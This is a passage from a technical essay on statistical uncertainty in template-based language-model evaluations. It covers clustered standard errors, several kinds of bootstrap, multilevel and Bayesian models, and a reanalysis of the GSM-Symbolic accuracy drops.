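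Yarkoni illustrates the mismatch by simulating 20 experiments on one well-known effect, each with 20 new participants and 200 trials per participant. The true effect is the same in every experiment. An analysis that ignores differences between people gives intervals so narrow that any one experiment's interval excludes most of the other experiments' estimates. Ignoring differences between stimuli also makes the intervals too narrow.

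Yarkoni also offers a practical test for deciding what to treat as random. A factor is fixed if it must stay the same for a second study to count as a replication, and random if it may differ without changing the research question. If another laboratory wrote 15 new sentences in which one person gives something to another, and GPT-2 small failed on them, few readers would say that the laboratory had studied a different task, because "indirect object identification" names a grammatical problem rather than a list of sentences. By this test the task's templates are random, and a researcher who prefers the narrow interval should say "on these 15 templates" wherever the result appears, including in the title.

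Abadie et al. and Yarkoni disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because both base the choice of standard error on the population the claim is about. Economists often have every state in their data, while psychologists rarely have every stimulus. Most research with templated prompts is closer to psychology in this respect.

*Observing effects in various contexts won't give us general psychological theories* (2021), a commentary on Yarkoni's article, argues instead that generalization comes from theories that explain what is general in a phenomenon, not from observing it in many settings. This defence partly applies to circuit research, since a correct account of how a model picks the right name should predict what it does with unfamiliar sentences. But researchers choose a circuit's edges by averaging over prompts from the templates, so they still have to test the account on sentences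 they didn't use to find it.

### Templates that nobody drew at random

The calculation for new templates treats the existing ones as random draws from a population, but in practice one or two authors write them. Wike and Church raised a similar objection to Clark in 1976, because experimenters rarely draw their words at random either. The same issue of the journal included *Discussion of Wike and Church's comments* (1976).

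The calculation does not require literal random sampling if the templates are *exchangeable*, meaning that before seeing any scores, the analyst has no reason to expect one template to be harder than another, or any two to be more alike than any other two. Swapping the templates' labels would not change the analyst's expectations. Bruno de Finetti proved that if the offsets in an unlimited sequence are exchangeable, they behave like independent draws from a common, unknown distribution. A claim about new templates requires the new ones to be exchangeable with the old.

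Near-duplicate templates violate this condition, and two pairs of the original 15 IOI templates are almost identical. If the templates in each pair had exactly the same offset, the 15 would provide as much information about template variation as 11.8 independent ones, and the standard error in the example would rise from 0.035 to 0.039. Counting the ABBA and BABA orders as 30 separate templates overstates the number of independent templates even more if a sentence is about equally hard in both orders.

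Selection is more damaging. An author may try a template, see the model fail, and drop it as a bad example of the task. Suppose that accuracies by template are roughly normal, with a mean of 80% and a standard deviation of 13 points, and that the author discards every template below 70%. The surviving templates average about 85%, and their standard deviation falls to less than 10 points. The template-level interval is then centred too high and is too narrow, and readers cannot detect this from the published data.

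Known differences between templates are easier to handle. If some templates contain an extra clause and the analyst expects them to be harder, the templates are not exchangeable as a single group, but they may be exchangeable within each type. The analyst can make a separate estimate for each type and state how common each type is in the population of interest.

None of this is a reason to return to item resampling for a claim about the task. Item resampling also assumes something about unwritten templates, that they add almost no variation of their own, which is harder to believe than exchangeability. The template-level interval is better regarded as a minimum for the uncertainty.

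How far it falls short depends partly on the author. One person's templates share habits of vocabulary, length and plot, and in IOI they also share the restriction to names of a single token. Add an offset for the author, with variance ω², to the model of the scores. With a single author the variance of the average becomes

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{s}) = \omega^2 + \frac{\tau^2}{T} + \frac{\sigma^2}{TK}$$

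Adding templates from the same author does not reduce ω², and templates from one author cannot be used to estimate it, just as a test with one template cannot be used to estimate τ². If authors differed by a standard deviation of five points, the standard error in the example would be 0.061 instead of 0.035. To estimate ω², researchers would need templates for the same task from several people who had not seen one another's sentences. With templates from one author, the interval applies to other sentences that this author might have written.

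## Standard errors and bootstraps that resample whole templates

The correct standard error derived earlier depends on τ² and σ², the variances between and within templates, and in practice the analyst knows neither. The simplest remedy is to treat each template as a single unit and measure uncertainty by how much results differ between templates, which avoids estimating the two variances separately. The analyst can do this with a formula or with a bootstrap that resamples whole templates.

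### The clustered standard error

For evaluations whose questions come in groups, Miller recommends the clustered standard error, which comes from the social sciences. Let $d_{ci}$ be the deviation of item *i* in cluster *c* from the mean of all *n* scores. Then

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{SE^2 + \frac{2}{n^2}\sum_c\sum_{i<j} d_{ci}\,d_{cj}}$$

The first term is the square of the ordinary standard error. The sum adds the products of deviations from the mean for every pair of different items in the same cluster. It leaves out pairs from different clusters because the formula assumes that clusters are independent. The 2 is there because a covariance counts twice in the variance of a sum. Each product is positive if both items lie on the same side of the mean and negative if they lie on opposite sides. If items in a cluster are no more alike than any others, the products roughly cancel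 and the ordinary standard error remains. If all the items in a cluster always get the same score, each cluster counts as one observation.

A shorter form is easier to use by hand. Apart from a negligible difference between *n* and *n* − 1 in the first term, the formula equals

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c\Big(\sum_i d_{ci}\Big)^2}$$

so the analyst needs only one number per template, the total of its items' deviations.

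Suppose that a model answers 100 items from each of five templates, with accuracies of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.60 and 0.50. The mean is 0.76. In the first template, 95 right answers lie 0.24 above the mean and five wrong ones lie 0.76 below it, for a total of 95 × 0.24 − 5 × 0.76 = 19. The other totals are 14, 9, −16 and −26, so the clustered standard error is

$$\frac{\sqrt{19^2+14^2+9^2+16^2+26^2}}{500} = \frac{\sqrt{1570}}{500} = 0.079$$

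The ordinary formula gives a standard error of √(0.76 × 0.24/500) = 0.019, about a quarter of the clustered one. To compare two models on the same items, the analyst applies the clustered formula to the differences between their scores.

### The cluster bootstrap and its alternatives

The formula covers averages. For other statistics, such as a ratio or a ranking, a *cluster bootstrap* does the same job:

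1. Group the item scores by template. If several models answered the items, keep all their scores on an item together.
2. Draw *T* templates at random from the *T* in the dataset, putting each back before the next draw.
3. Combine all the items of the drawn templates into a new dataset. A template drawn twice contributes all its items twice, under two different labels.
4. Compute the statistic on the new dataset.
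5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several thousand times.
6. Take the standard deviation of the results as the standard error. For a 95% percentile interval, take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

The labels in step 3 matter when the statistic comes from a model with a term for each template, because a shared label would merge the two copies into one large template.

Other bootstraps differ in what they redraw. An ordinary bootstrap draws from all 500 items at once. A bootstrap within templates redraws 100 items from each template separately, so every template is always present. A two-stage bootstrap, also called nested or hierarchical, draws whole templates and then redraws the items inside each one. For the mean in the example they give:

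| Bootstrap | Standard error | What varies in the imagined repeat of the study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.019 | Fillers, and how many items come from each of the five templates |
| Within templates | 0.017 | Fillers only |
| Cluster | 0.079 | Templates and fillers |
| Two-stage | 0.081 | Templates and fillers, with the variation from fillers counted twice |

The bootstrap within templates is the right one for a claim about new fillers in these five templates. For a claim about the task in general, the choice is between the cluster and two-stage versions. The cluster version already reflects variation at both the template and item levels, although *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives this as the reason the two-stage version is more conservative. A template's observed accuracy depends partly on which fillers it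 got, so the spread of the five accuracies includes that noise, and redrawing the items adds it again. The extra noise is trivial with 100 items per template, but if there were many templates and no real differences between them, the two-stage standard error would be about 40% too large.

*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) uses the two-stage version on the IOI task. It studies Pythia, a family of language models with copies saved throughout training. Early in training, these models give the repeated name a higher logit than the correct one. Dahiya and Blondin selected attention heads that seemed to cause the error and replaced each head's output with its average over prompts without a repeated name. They used one set of names and templates to compute the averages and another to measure the effect. In all four models tested, the logit difference moved towards the correct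 name, by 0.18 to 0.80, and the interval excluded zero. On a stricter measure, which also requires the correct name to gain on an unrelated third name, the interval excluded zero in only two of the four. Using different templates for different steps protects against circular reasoning, but it leaves few for the final measurement.

None of these bootstraps accounts for fillers that recur across templates, a structure that calls for resampling both templates and fillers. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) notes this limit of its own two-stage bootstrap, which resamples 53 top-level units and then the cases within each, although the units share cases.

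### When there are only a few templates

With five templates, even a standard error of 0.079 is too small. The cluster bootstrap measures the spread of the five template accuracies around their own average, which is smaller than their spread around the unknown grand mean. The usual correction multiplies the variance by *T*/(*T* − 1), here 5/4, which raises the standard error to 0.089. Miller's formula lacks this factor, so it also gives 0.079.

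The multiplier of 1.96 is also too small, because it is right only when the standard error is known exactly, and an estimate from five numbers could easily be far off. Student's *t* distribution with *T* − 1 degrees of freedom accounts for this (economists write *G* − 1, for the number of groups). With four degrees of freedom the multiplier is 2.78, and the 95% interval becomes 0.76 ± 0.25, compared with ± 0.04 from item resampling.

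The simplest way to get this result is to compute one accuracy per template and put the five accuracies into an ordinary one-sample *t* interval. The 500 items then matter only through those five numbers. When every template has the same number of items and the templates' accuracies follow a normal distribution, the interval is exact. Under the same conditions, an uncorrected interval of 1.96 cluster-bootstrap standard errors either way performs as follows:

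| Templates | Actual coverage of the uncorrected 95% interval | Factor by which it should be wider |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 85% | 1.58 |
| 15 | 92% | 1.13 |
| 25 | 93% | 1.07 |
| 100 | 95% | 1.02 |

For a dataset with 15 templates, resampling templates instead of items usually matters far more than correcting for the small number of clusters, though both matter with only five templates.

#### An interval that runs past 1

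The corrected interval for the five templates runs from 0.514 to 1.006, though no accuracy can exceed 1. The *t* interval is symmetric and assumes that template accuracies are roughly normal, but here three are near 1 and two are far below it. Cutting the interval off at 1 removes the impossible values but doesn't correct the assumption, which also affects the lower limit.

One alternative is to convert each template's accuracy *p* to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), compute the *t* interval on that scale and convert the limits back. This gives 0.48 to 0.95, which stays between 0 and 1. However, this interval is for the accuracy of a template with average log-odds, about 0.81, rather than for the average accuracy, 0.76.

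The overshoot does not justify returning to the narrow interval of 0.72 to 0.80, which excludes the accuracy of all five templates. Five templates with such different accuracies provide little information about the average over all possible templates. A paper with so few templates should report the accuracy of each one, since readers will learn more from those five numbers than from any interval.

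#### Unequal templates

MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022) warn in *Cluster-Robust Inference* that the *t* correction is often not nearly enough, and that no number of clusters is safe in general. Inference can be fairly reliable with 20 clusters in favourable cases and can fail with 200 or more in unfavourable ones, depending mostly on how unequal the clusters are. In one simulation they cite, one of 201 clusters contained half of the sample, and tests at the 5% level gave false positives nearly 50% of the time.

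Generating the same number of items from each template avoids this problem. It is harder to avoid the related problem of having too few templates in one of the groups being compared. If a researcher compares polite and blunt requests using 14 polite templates but only one blunt one, the data contain almost no information about how much blunt templates vary, and adding polite templates does not help. MacKinnon and colleagues note that the usual clustered standard error for such a comparison can easily be too small by a factor of five or more.

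#### The wild cluster bootstrap

MacKinnon and colleagues recommend the wild cluster bootstrap as a routine check for regression models with clustered data. Cameron, Gelbach and Miller introduced it to many economists in a 2008 paper on inference with clustered errors. The method keeps every template and randomly flips the sign of each one's deviations from a hypothesised value, instead of resampling the templates.

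Suppose an analyst wants to test whether the model's true average accuracy is 0.55. The accuracies on the five templates differ from that value by 0.40, 0.35, 0.30, 0.05 and −0.05, for a total of 1.05. If the true average is 0.55 and deviations in either direction are equally likely, each deviation could just as well have had the opposite sign. The analyst flips the signs of whole templates in every combination, recomputes the *t* statistic each time, and counts how often it is at least as far from zero as the observed one. For a simple mean with equal-sized templates, comparing the totals' distances from zero gives the same count. Six of the 32 combinations have a total of at least 1.05 or at most −1.05, so the p-value is 6/32, or 0.19.

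The *t* test gives a *p*-value of 0.08 for the same hypothesis. The uncorrected cluster bootstrap standard error gives 0.008, which would count as strong evidence against the hypothesis.

With five templates, the wild bootstrap can never give a p-value below 2/32 (0.0625), because two of the 32 sign combinations, the observed one and its reverse, always count toward it. It therefore cannot reject any value at the 5% level, so a 95% interval built from it would exclude nothing. Rejecting a value at that level takes at least six templates. At the 10% level, the bootstrap with five templates rejects only values below 0.50 or above 0.95, so the 90% interval runs from the accuracy of the worst template to that of the best. Other versions multiply the deviations by more than two possible values, which gives finer p-values but adds no information about unwritten templates. Flipping signs also assumes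 that the deviations are distributed symmetrically, so the method does not solve the problem of accuracies that bunch near 1.

Resampling few clusters can also be unreliable when the outcome is rare. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested two models on 20 items under three framings and several other conditions, with 84 responses per item. For one effect on harmful compliance, the ordinary test gave p = 0.025 and the cluster bootstrap gave p = 0.18. The effect had the same sign in 99.5% of the bootstrap draws, but some draws contained almost no variation in harmful responses, which made their standard errors unstable. The paper keeps the smaller p-value as its main result. Since there are only 20 clusters and two defensible tests give such different results, it would be safer to call the effect suggestive.

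#### Small evaluations and Bayesian intervals

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against normal-based intervals for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. These intervals rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which averages of many independent quantities are approximately normal. They simulated tests with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, so they knew the true accuracy and could count how often each interval contained it. With 100 independent questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. The ordinary bootstrap also did badly in small samples. On a real 20-question test of tool use, some normal-based intervals extended above 1 and others had zero width because the model had answered every question correctly.

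They also simulated clustered questions, drawing each task's accuracy from a beta distribution (which only takes values between 0 and 1) around the model's overall accuracy. With small samples, neither the ordinary nor the clustered standard error gave intervals with the right coverage. A Bayesian model with the same clustered structure gave the right coverage at every sample size. The Bayesian model starts from a broad prior distribution for the overall accuracy and for how much the tasks differ, then updates both from the data. Its intervals cannot go above 1, and they keep some width even after a perfect score.

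The comparison favours the Bayesian model in two ways. First, the simulations drew the true values from the model's own priors, which guarantees correct coverage on average. When Bowyer and colleagues mismatched the priors, the Bayesian intervals still generally did no worse than the normal-based ones. Second, the clustered intervals used Miller's formula with normal multipliers, without the *T*/(*T* − 1) factor or the *t* distribution, so the simulations do not show how much those corrections would have helped.

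For a claim about a task in general, their warning about small samples applies to the number of templates, not the number of prompts.

### Published results before and after clustering

Miller calculated both standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
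| DROP | 9,622 | 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 problems | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

DROP and RACE-H are reading tests, and MGSM consists of school mathematics problems, each translated into several languages. If the clusters within each benchmark were equal in size, these ratios would imply intraclass correlations of roughly 0.5 for DROP, 0.3 for MGSM and 0.1 for RACE-H. DROP has the largest ratio because it has the highest correlation and the most questions per cluster, about 16.

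Resampling whole clusters can widen intervals without changing a conclusion. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), Wang, Yuan and colleagues asked four models to propose an experiment based on each of 200 small groups of research papers. A judge model then compared every pair of proposals for the same group, six pairs per group and 1,200 in all. Resampling the 200 groups instead of the 1,200 pairs widened the intervals for the models' strengths by 11% to 27%, but the ranking of the four models stayed the same in all 10,000 bootstrap draws under both methods. Each group had only six comparisons, and even the closest two models differed by 0.52 in estimated strength. The intervals from resampling groups extended only about 0.15 to either side of each estimate.

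Close rankings are more vulnerable. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) examines ten leading models on a public leaderboard for MMLU-Pro, an exam with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. Kotawala calls a gap between two models *resolved* if the exam has enough questions to detect a gap of that size 80% of the time in a test at the 5% level. Treating questions as independent leaves four of the nine gaps between neighbours in the ranking unresolved, and clustering them by subject leaves six unresolved.

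Of the two gaps that change category, the one between the fifth and sixth models is more doubtful. The fourth and fifth models differ by 6.6 points, and the number of questions needed rises from about 430 to 13,621, slightly more than the exam has. That gap is 2.6 clustered standard errors from zero, so it remains significant at the 5% level. The fifth and sixth models differ by 1.9 points, and their gap falls from 4.0 standard errors to about 1.6, so the evidence for it largely disappears.

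The clusters here are subjects, and if the exam's 14 subjects are the whole population of interest, the original count of four unresolved gaps stands. When Kotawala tried other groupings, random groups left the original four unresolved, as expected, and splitting each subject in half left five. Grouping questions by difficulty left all nine unresolved, but those groups come from the models' own scores and are not sampled from a larger population.

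The clearest example with actual templates is *The Frontier Must Grow* (Schröder, 2026), a study of self-training. Qwen3-4B, a small language model, wrote short programs and predicted their output. An interpreter supplied the correct output, and the model trained on programs whose output it had predicted wrongly at least once. Schröder repeated this for three rounds in each of four training runs. The exam had 889 programs generated from 25 templates. The success criterion, set in advance, required every round to improve on the previous one in at least three of the four runs. A statistical test that treated the 889 programs as independent found an improvement in all 12 rounds.

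Schröder also reported intervals clustered by template, with the *T*/(*T* − 1) factor and 24 degrees of freedom. The intervals for the gains in the first two rounds still excluded zero in every run. The interval for the third-round gain excluded zero in only one run when two-sided and in two runs when one-sided, so the results would have failed a template-level version of the criterion.

In one run, the third round gained 93 items and lost 39, a net improvement of 6.1 percentage points with an item-level p-value of about one in a million. The item-level standard error of this improvement is 1.3 points, while Schröder's one-sided limit implies a template-level standard error of about 3.9 points. Another run gained only 3.5 points but just passed the one-sided test because its gain varied less between templates.

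A later exam with 2,340 new items from 78 templates supported the third-round gain. The gain averaged 2.9 points over the four runs, with an interval from 1.1 to 5.0 that allowed for variation in both templates and runs. The first-round gain, which had looked reliable at both the item and template levels, shrank to 0.4 points, with an interval that included zero. Schröder had built the original exam from items that the untrained model got wrong, so scores on it were likely to rise after any change to the model. Clustering cannot correct for that.

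Clustering by template also does not account for chance in training. Schröder retrained the third-round models on the same data, changing only the random seed, and one retrained model beat its original by 87 items to 57, a significant difference on the item-level test (p = 0.008).

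## Multilevel models, and what they did to the GSM-Symbolic result

A cluster bootstrap measures how much results differ between templates without describing the differences. A *multilevel model* describes them with a regression equation that includes a random effect for each template. The analyst can then adjust for other properties of an item, such as the size of its numbers, and estimate how well a language model does on each template.

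In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 grade-school word problems from the GSM8K test into templates and generated 50 variants of each by changing the names and numbers. Most of the 25 language models they tested scored lower on the variants than on the originals, and Mirzadeh et al. interpreted these drops as a limit on the models' reasoning. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran 20 of the models and tested the drops with a multilevel regression. One of the 20, Microsoft's small model Phi-2, answered 60.0% of the originals and 39.7% of the variants correctly.

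### From logistic regression to random slopes

Right-or-wrong answers call for *logistic regression*, which predicts the log-odds of a right answer, written logit(*p*), instead of the probability *p* itself. Let *x* be 0 for an original question and 1 for a variant. Then

$$\mathrm{logit}(p_i) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_i$$

For Phi-2, the log-odds of a right answer are 0.41 on the originals and −0.42 on the variants, so β₁ is about −0.82. Exponentiating β₁ gives an *odds ratio* of 0.44, so the odds on a variant are 44% of the odds on an original. This regression treats all 5,100 items as independent.

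A *random intercept* adds the template's offset, now on the log-odds scale:

$$\mathrm{logit}(p_{ti}) = \beta_0 + u_t + \beta_1 x_{ti}, \qquad u_t \sim N(0, \tau^2)$$

Długosz and colleagues fitted this regression, written in common statistical software as `Correct ~ Variant + (1|Id)`, where Id is the template's number. The coefficient β₁ now compares an original with variants of the same problem.

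Adding the intercept lowers Phi-2's odds ratio from 0.44 to 0.23, although the accuracies haven't changed. The template offsets have a standard deviation of about 2.5 on the log-odds scale, so Phi-2 nearly always succeeds on some templates and nearly always fails on others. On those templates, even a large change in log-odds barely affects accuracy. The log-odds change within each template therefore has to be larger than the overall accuracies suggest to produce a 20-point drop.

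The random intercept still assumes that switching to a variant changes the log-odds by the same amount in every template. A *random slope* removes that assumption by giving each template its own deviation $v_t$ from the average effect:

$$\mathrm{logit}(p_{ti}) = (\beta_0 + u_t) + (\beta_1 + v_t)\,x_{ti}$$

Leaving out the slope can make an effect look far too certain. The arithmetic is easier in percentage points. Suppose a researcher writes 15 templates, each in a polite and a blunt tone, and generates *K* items per template in each tone. The templates' difficulties cancel out of the comparison, and the variance of the estimated effect of tone is

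$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\beta_1) = \frac{\tau_v^2}{T} + \frac{2\sigma^2}{TK}$$

where τ_v² is the variance of the slopes. Let *K* be 500, σ² be 0.144 as before, and the effect of tone vary between templates with a standard deviation of eight points. The standard error is then 2.2 points. A regression with only a random intercept omits the first term and reports about 0.6. If polite requests score three points higher on average, the first calculation puts the effect 1.4 standard errors from zero and the second puts it 4.8 from zero.

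In 2013 Barr and colleagues argued for a "maximal" model, which includes every random slope that the design allows. Psychologists have not agreed on whether to use it. *SpaVerb-WN*, a study of how quickly people read 4,562 Spanish verbs aloud, adopts the maximal structure to avoid false positives, but warns that so many random effects can reduce sensitivity or leave the model with more parameters than the data support. *Apparent Talker Variability and Speaking Style Similarity Can Enhance Comprehension*, an experiment on accented speech, describes the main rival approach, which adds a slope only if it significantly improves the fit. That rule is risky with few templates, because a test based on 15 of them can easily miss variation large enough to triple the standard error.

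### Partial pooling and small numbers of templates

A multilevel model also estimates each template's own accuracy, and it does so by *partial pooling*. It moves the observed accuracy of a template towards the overall average, and moves it further when the template has few items. In the simple linear case, the estimate keeps this fraction of the template's observed distance from the average:

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/K}$$

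With the earlier values of 0.016 for τ² and 0.144 for σ², the fraction for a template with five items is 0.36. If a language model's overall accuracy is 80% and it gets three of the five items right, its observed accuracy on the template is 60% and the estimate is about 73%. The estimate is higher because the model could easily have got only three right by bad luck. With 500 items and the same observed accuracy, the fraction is 0.98 and the estimate is close to 60%.

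This works only if τ² is estimated well, which depends on the number of templates. With five templates, even if each had unlimited items, the estimated standard deviation between templates would fall between 35% and 167% of the true value 95% of the time. With 15 templates the range is 63% to 137%, and with 100 it is 86% to 114%. These figures assume normally distributed offsets. A random slope adds a second variance to estimate, and a correlation between slopes and intercepts.

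Software often reports problems in such cases. The fitting procedure may not converge, meaning that it stops before finding a clear best set of values. It may also estimate the variance between templates as exactly zero, in which case the regression gives the same narrow standard errors as item resampling. *ManyBabies 3*, a study of infants across many laboratories, started from a nearly maximal model and removed random effects, the theoretically less important ones first, until the fit converged. This procedure is common, but the effects it removes because they cannot be estimated from the data may not be small.

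### What a Bayesian version adds

A Bayesian multilevel model gives a distribution of plausible values for each quantity, including the variance between templates, so every interval reflects uncertainty about that variance. The prior also keeps the estimated variance from being exactly zero.

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework and software package of this kind from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems. An analyst specifies the levels of the data, such as items within benchmarks within domains, and the software samples from the resulting distributions with four parallel simulations. If their results disagree, the fit has failed. Luettgau and colleagues recommend the method especially for expensive tests with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation.

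In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempted 1,257 coding items and 6,768 reasoning items, with estimated accuracies of 47% and 84%. Averaging all items gives about 78%, because most of them are reasoning items, whereas the multilevel estimate of overall performance lies midway between the two domain accuracies. The item average weights each domain by its number of items, while the multilevel estimate weights the domains about equally. Luettgau and colleagues describe the item average as an overestimate, but it is better described as measuring a different quantity.

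Another example compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks. GPT-4o was better on two of them, according to both ordinary *t*-tests and the Bayesian intervals.

The choice of prior matters more when there are few groups. For the spread between domains, Luettgau and colleagues use a prior that puts 95% of its probability on a standard deviation below 0.2 on the log-odds scale, yet the two domains in their first example are 1.8 apart on that scale. Each domain had thousands of items, enough to outweigh the prior when estimating that domain, but two domains are too few to outweigh it when estimating the spread between them. In GSM-Symbolic, the estimated standard deviation between templates is between 2.2 and 4.2, depending on the language model. An analyst who used the same tight prior on a dataset with five templates could get intervals that are much too narrow.

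Luettgau and colleagues also propose treating two language models as performing equally if one model's interval lies wholly inside the other's. Under this rule, two models can count as equal only because one was measured imprecisely, since a very wide interval from ten items will contain almost any narrow one. It is better to use the posterior distribution of the difference between the models to calculate, for example, the probability that the difference is smaller than two points.

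*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares the HiBayES approach with ordinary intervals, item resampling and the cluster bootstrap. On a test of AI agents, the Bayesian estimates of how much extra reasoning helps were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from the cluster bootstrap. This stability is useful, but it doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, because a prior pulls small-sample estimates towards the same values whether or not those values are right.

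### The original GSM-Symbolic claim and an early critique

Mirzadeh and colleagues built each template by marking the names and numbers in a GSM8K question as variables and setting a range for each, with conditions that keep the answer a whole number. They divided the 5,000 variants into 50 sets of 100, each with one variant of every template. For each question, they gave the language models eight worked examples first and had them reason step by step.

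Accuracy varied across the 50 sets by more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and around 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. On the original questions, 21 of the 25 models scored towards the upper end of their spread, often more than one standard deviation above its centre. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some originals had leaked into the training data. They also hypothesised that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically. Two further experiments, with longer problems and with added irrelevant clauses, supported this hypothesis.

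The ICLR blog post *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, written in November 2024, objected that the variation between sets is unsurprising. If a model's accuracy is 80%, its scores on 50 sets of 100 unrelated questions would typically span about 18 percentage points from sampling error alone. The observed spreads are narrower because every set uses the same templates.

The critique then tested the drop separately for each of the 25 models with Fisher's exact test, which compares two percentages as if they came from unrelated questions. Three models did significantly worse on the variants, one did significantly better, and 21 showed no significant difference.

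Two of these four significant results, those for Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B, probably come from an error in the published figures. Both are among five base models for which Mirzadeh and colleagues reported exactly the same accuracy and standard deviation on the variants as for the instruction-tuned versions. When Długosz and colleagues reran the two models, Gemma-7B's drop shrank from 24.4 points to 0.3, and Llama-3-8B's gain of 13.6 points became a drop of 7.6. Długosz and colleagues attribute the differences between their results and the original ones mainly to changed model versions, but a copying error is more likely because the largest differences all involve these five base models.

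### Refitting 20 models with template intercepts

Długosz and colleagues fitted the random-intercept regression separately for each of 20 models with publicly available weights, leaving out four from OpenAI and one that they could not run. They then resampled the 100 templates 2,000 times and refitted the regression each time. The *p*-value is twice the share of refits in which the effect had the less common sign.

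Eight of the 20 models showed a significant change, in every case a drop:

| Model | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on variants | *p* | Odds ratio | Odds ratio, controlling for number size | *p*, controlling for number size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-2 | 60.0% | 39.7% | <0.001 | 0.23 | 0.31 | <0.001 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.0% | 79.4% | 0.013 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.239 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.0% | 61.1% | 0.024 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.013 |
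| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 | 36.0% | 27.5% | 0.025 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.207 |
| Llama-3-8B | 55.0% | 47.4% | 0.026 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.013 |
| Gemma-2B | 19.0% | 12.0% | 0.030 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.081 |
| Mathstral-7B | 82.0% | 75.1% | 0.042 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.046 |
| Gemma-7B-it | 31.0% | 22.8% | 0.043 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.133 |

Testing 20 models at the 5% level produces about one false positive on average even if no model has really changed. The Holm correction guards against this by multiplying the smallest *p*-value by 20, the next by 19, and so on. Only Phi-2's result remains significant after the correction. The next smallest corrected *p*-value is 0.25, for Phi-3.5-mini.

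The rerun also directly measures how similar a template's items are. Phi-2's accuracy had a standard deviation of 3.4 points across the 50 sets, compared with the 4.9 expected for sets of 100 unrelated questions. Every set contains the same templates, so differences between templates don't contribute to the variation between sets. Those differences therefore account for the missing variance, which is about half of the total. With an intraclass correlation of 0.5, the 5,000 variants carry about as much information about Phi-2's average accuracy as 200 independent questions. The clustering is even clearer for Gemma-2-27B-it, which got all variants right or all variants wrong on 56 of the 100 templates.

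In this comparison, though, accounting for templates makes the test more sensitive, because the originals and variants share their templates. Fisher's test ignores this pairing and counts differences in difficulty between templates as noise, which is probably one reason the earlier critique found so few significant drops.

### Larger numbers in the variants

The drop might be due to the larger numbers in the variants. In one original problem, a child has 62 toys, made up of 31 building blocks, eight stuffed animals, nine stacking rings and an unknown number of bouncy balls. The ICLR Blogposts critique points out that the template draws the total from 100 to 500 and the answer from 85 to 200, so it cannot generate the original problem, whose answer is 14. The critique estimated that Phi-3.5-mini had an 82.1% chance of doing all three sums correctly with the template's numbers and an 86.6%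 chance with numbers closer to the original. That 4.5-point gap is most of the 5.9-point drop originally reported for Phi-3.5-mini, but the calculation covers only one template.

Długosz and colleagues compared the numbers in all the original questions with those in all the variants. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, was 0.12. This means that at some value, the share of numbers below it is 12 percentage points higher in the originals than in the variants. The *p*-value, below 0.001, is too small because its calculation assumes that numbers from the same template are independent. The shift doesn't depend on the *p*-value, because it is measured directly from the two sets of questions.

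Mirzadeh and colleagues had already defended their number ranges. They write that they kept the ranges close to those in GSM8K to test logic rather than arithmetic, and that language models remain accurate at arithmetic within these ranges.

To test whether the size of the numbers matters, Długosz and colleagues added up the base-10 logarithms of all the whole numbers written as digits in each question and included the total in the regression. The total is 5.1 for the original toy problem and 7.4 for a variant with 238 toys, 71 blocks, 47 animals and 30 rings. For Phi-2, each additional unit multiplies the odds of a right answer by 0.76, so the larger numbers in this variant would cut the odds by almost half.

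With this control in place, the drop lost significance in four of the eight models, but larger numbers did not necessarily explain all of the drop in those four. In log-odds, the effect shrank by about half for Phi-3.5-mini and by 40% for Mistral-7B-Instruct, but only by about a fifth for Gemma-2B and Gemma-7B-it. Gemma-2B's odds ratio changed only slightly, from 0.42 to 0.49, but its *p*-value rose from 0.030 to 0.081, crossing the significance threshold. The measure ignores decimals, fractions and the size of intermediate results, so it may miss part of the difficulty.

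The Phi-2 results are better evidence that arithmetic matters. When Długosz and colleagues had the model write a short Python program for each problem, so that the computer did the arithmetic, its 20-point drop on the variants became a 3.6-point gain with one prompt and a 2.2-point drop with another. Changing the prompt also changes other things, but the difference is too large to be explained by a threshold.

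Długosz and colleagues base some of their other explanations for individual models on weaker comparisons. They suggest that Gemma-2-9B relies on learned patterns because its drop was significant with the original prompt but not with any of four alternatives. But the drop was still 5.5 points with a simple rewording, compared with 7.9 with the original prompt. To conclude that rewording removed the effect, they would need to test the difference between the two drops.

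### Where single fits and resampling disagree

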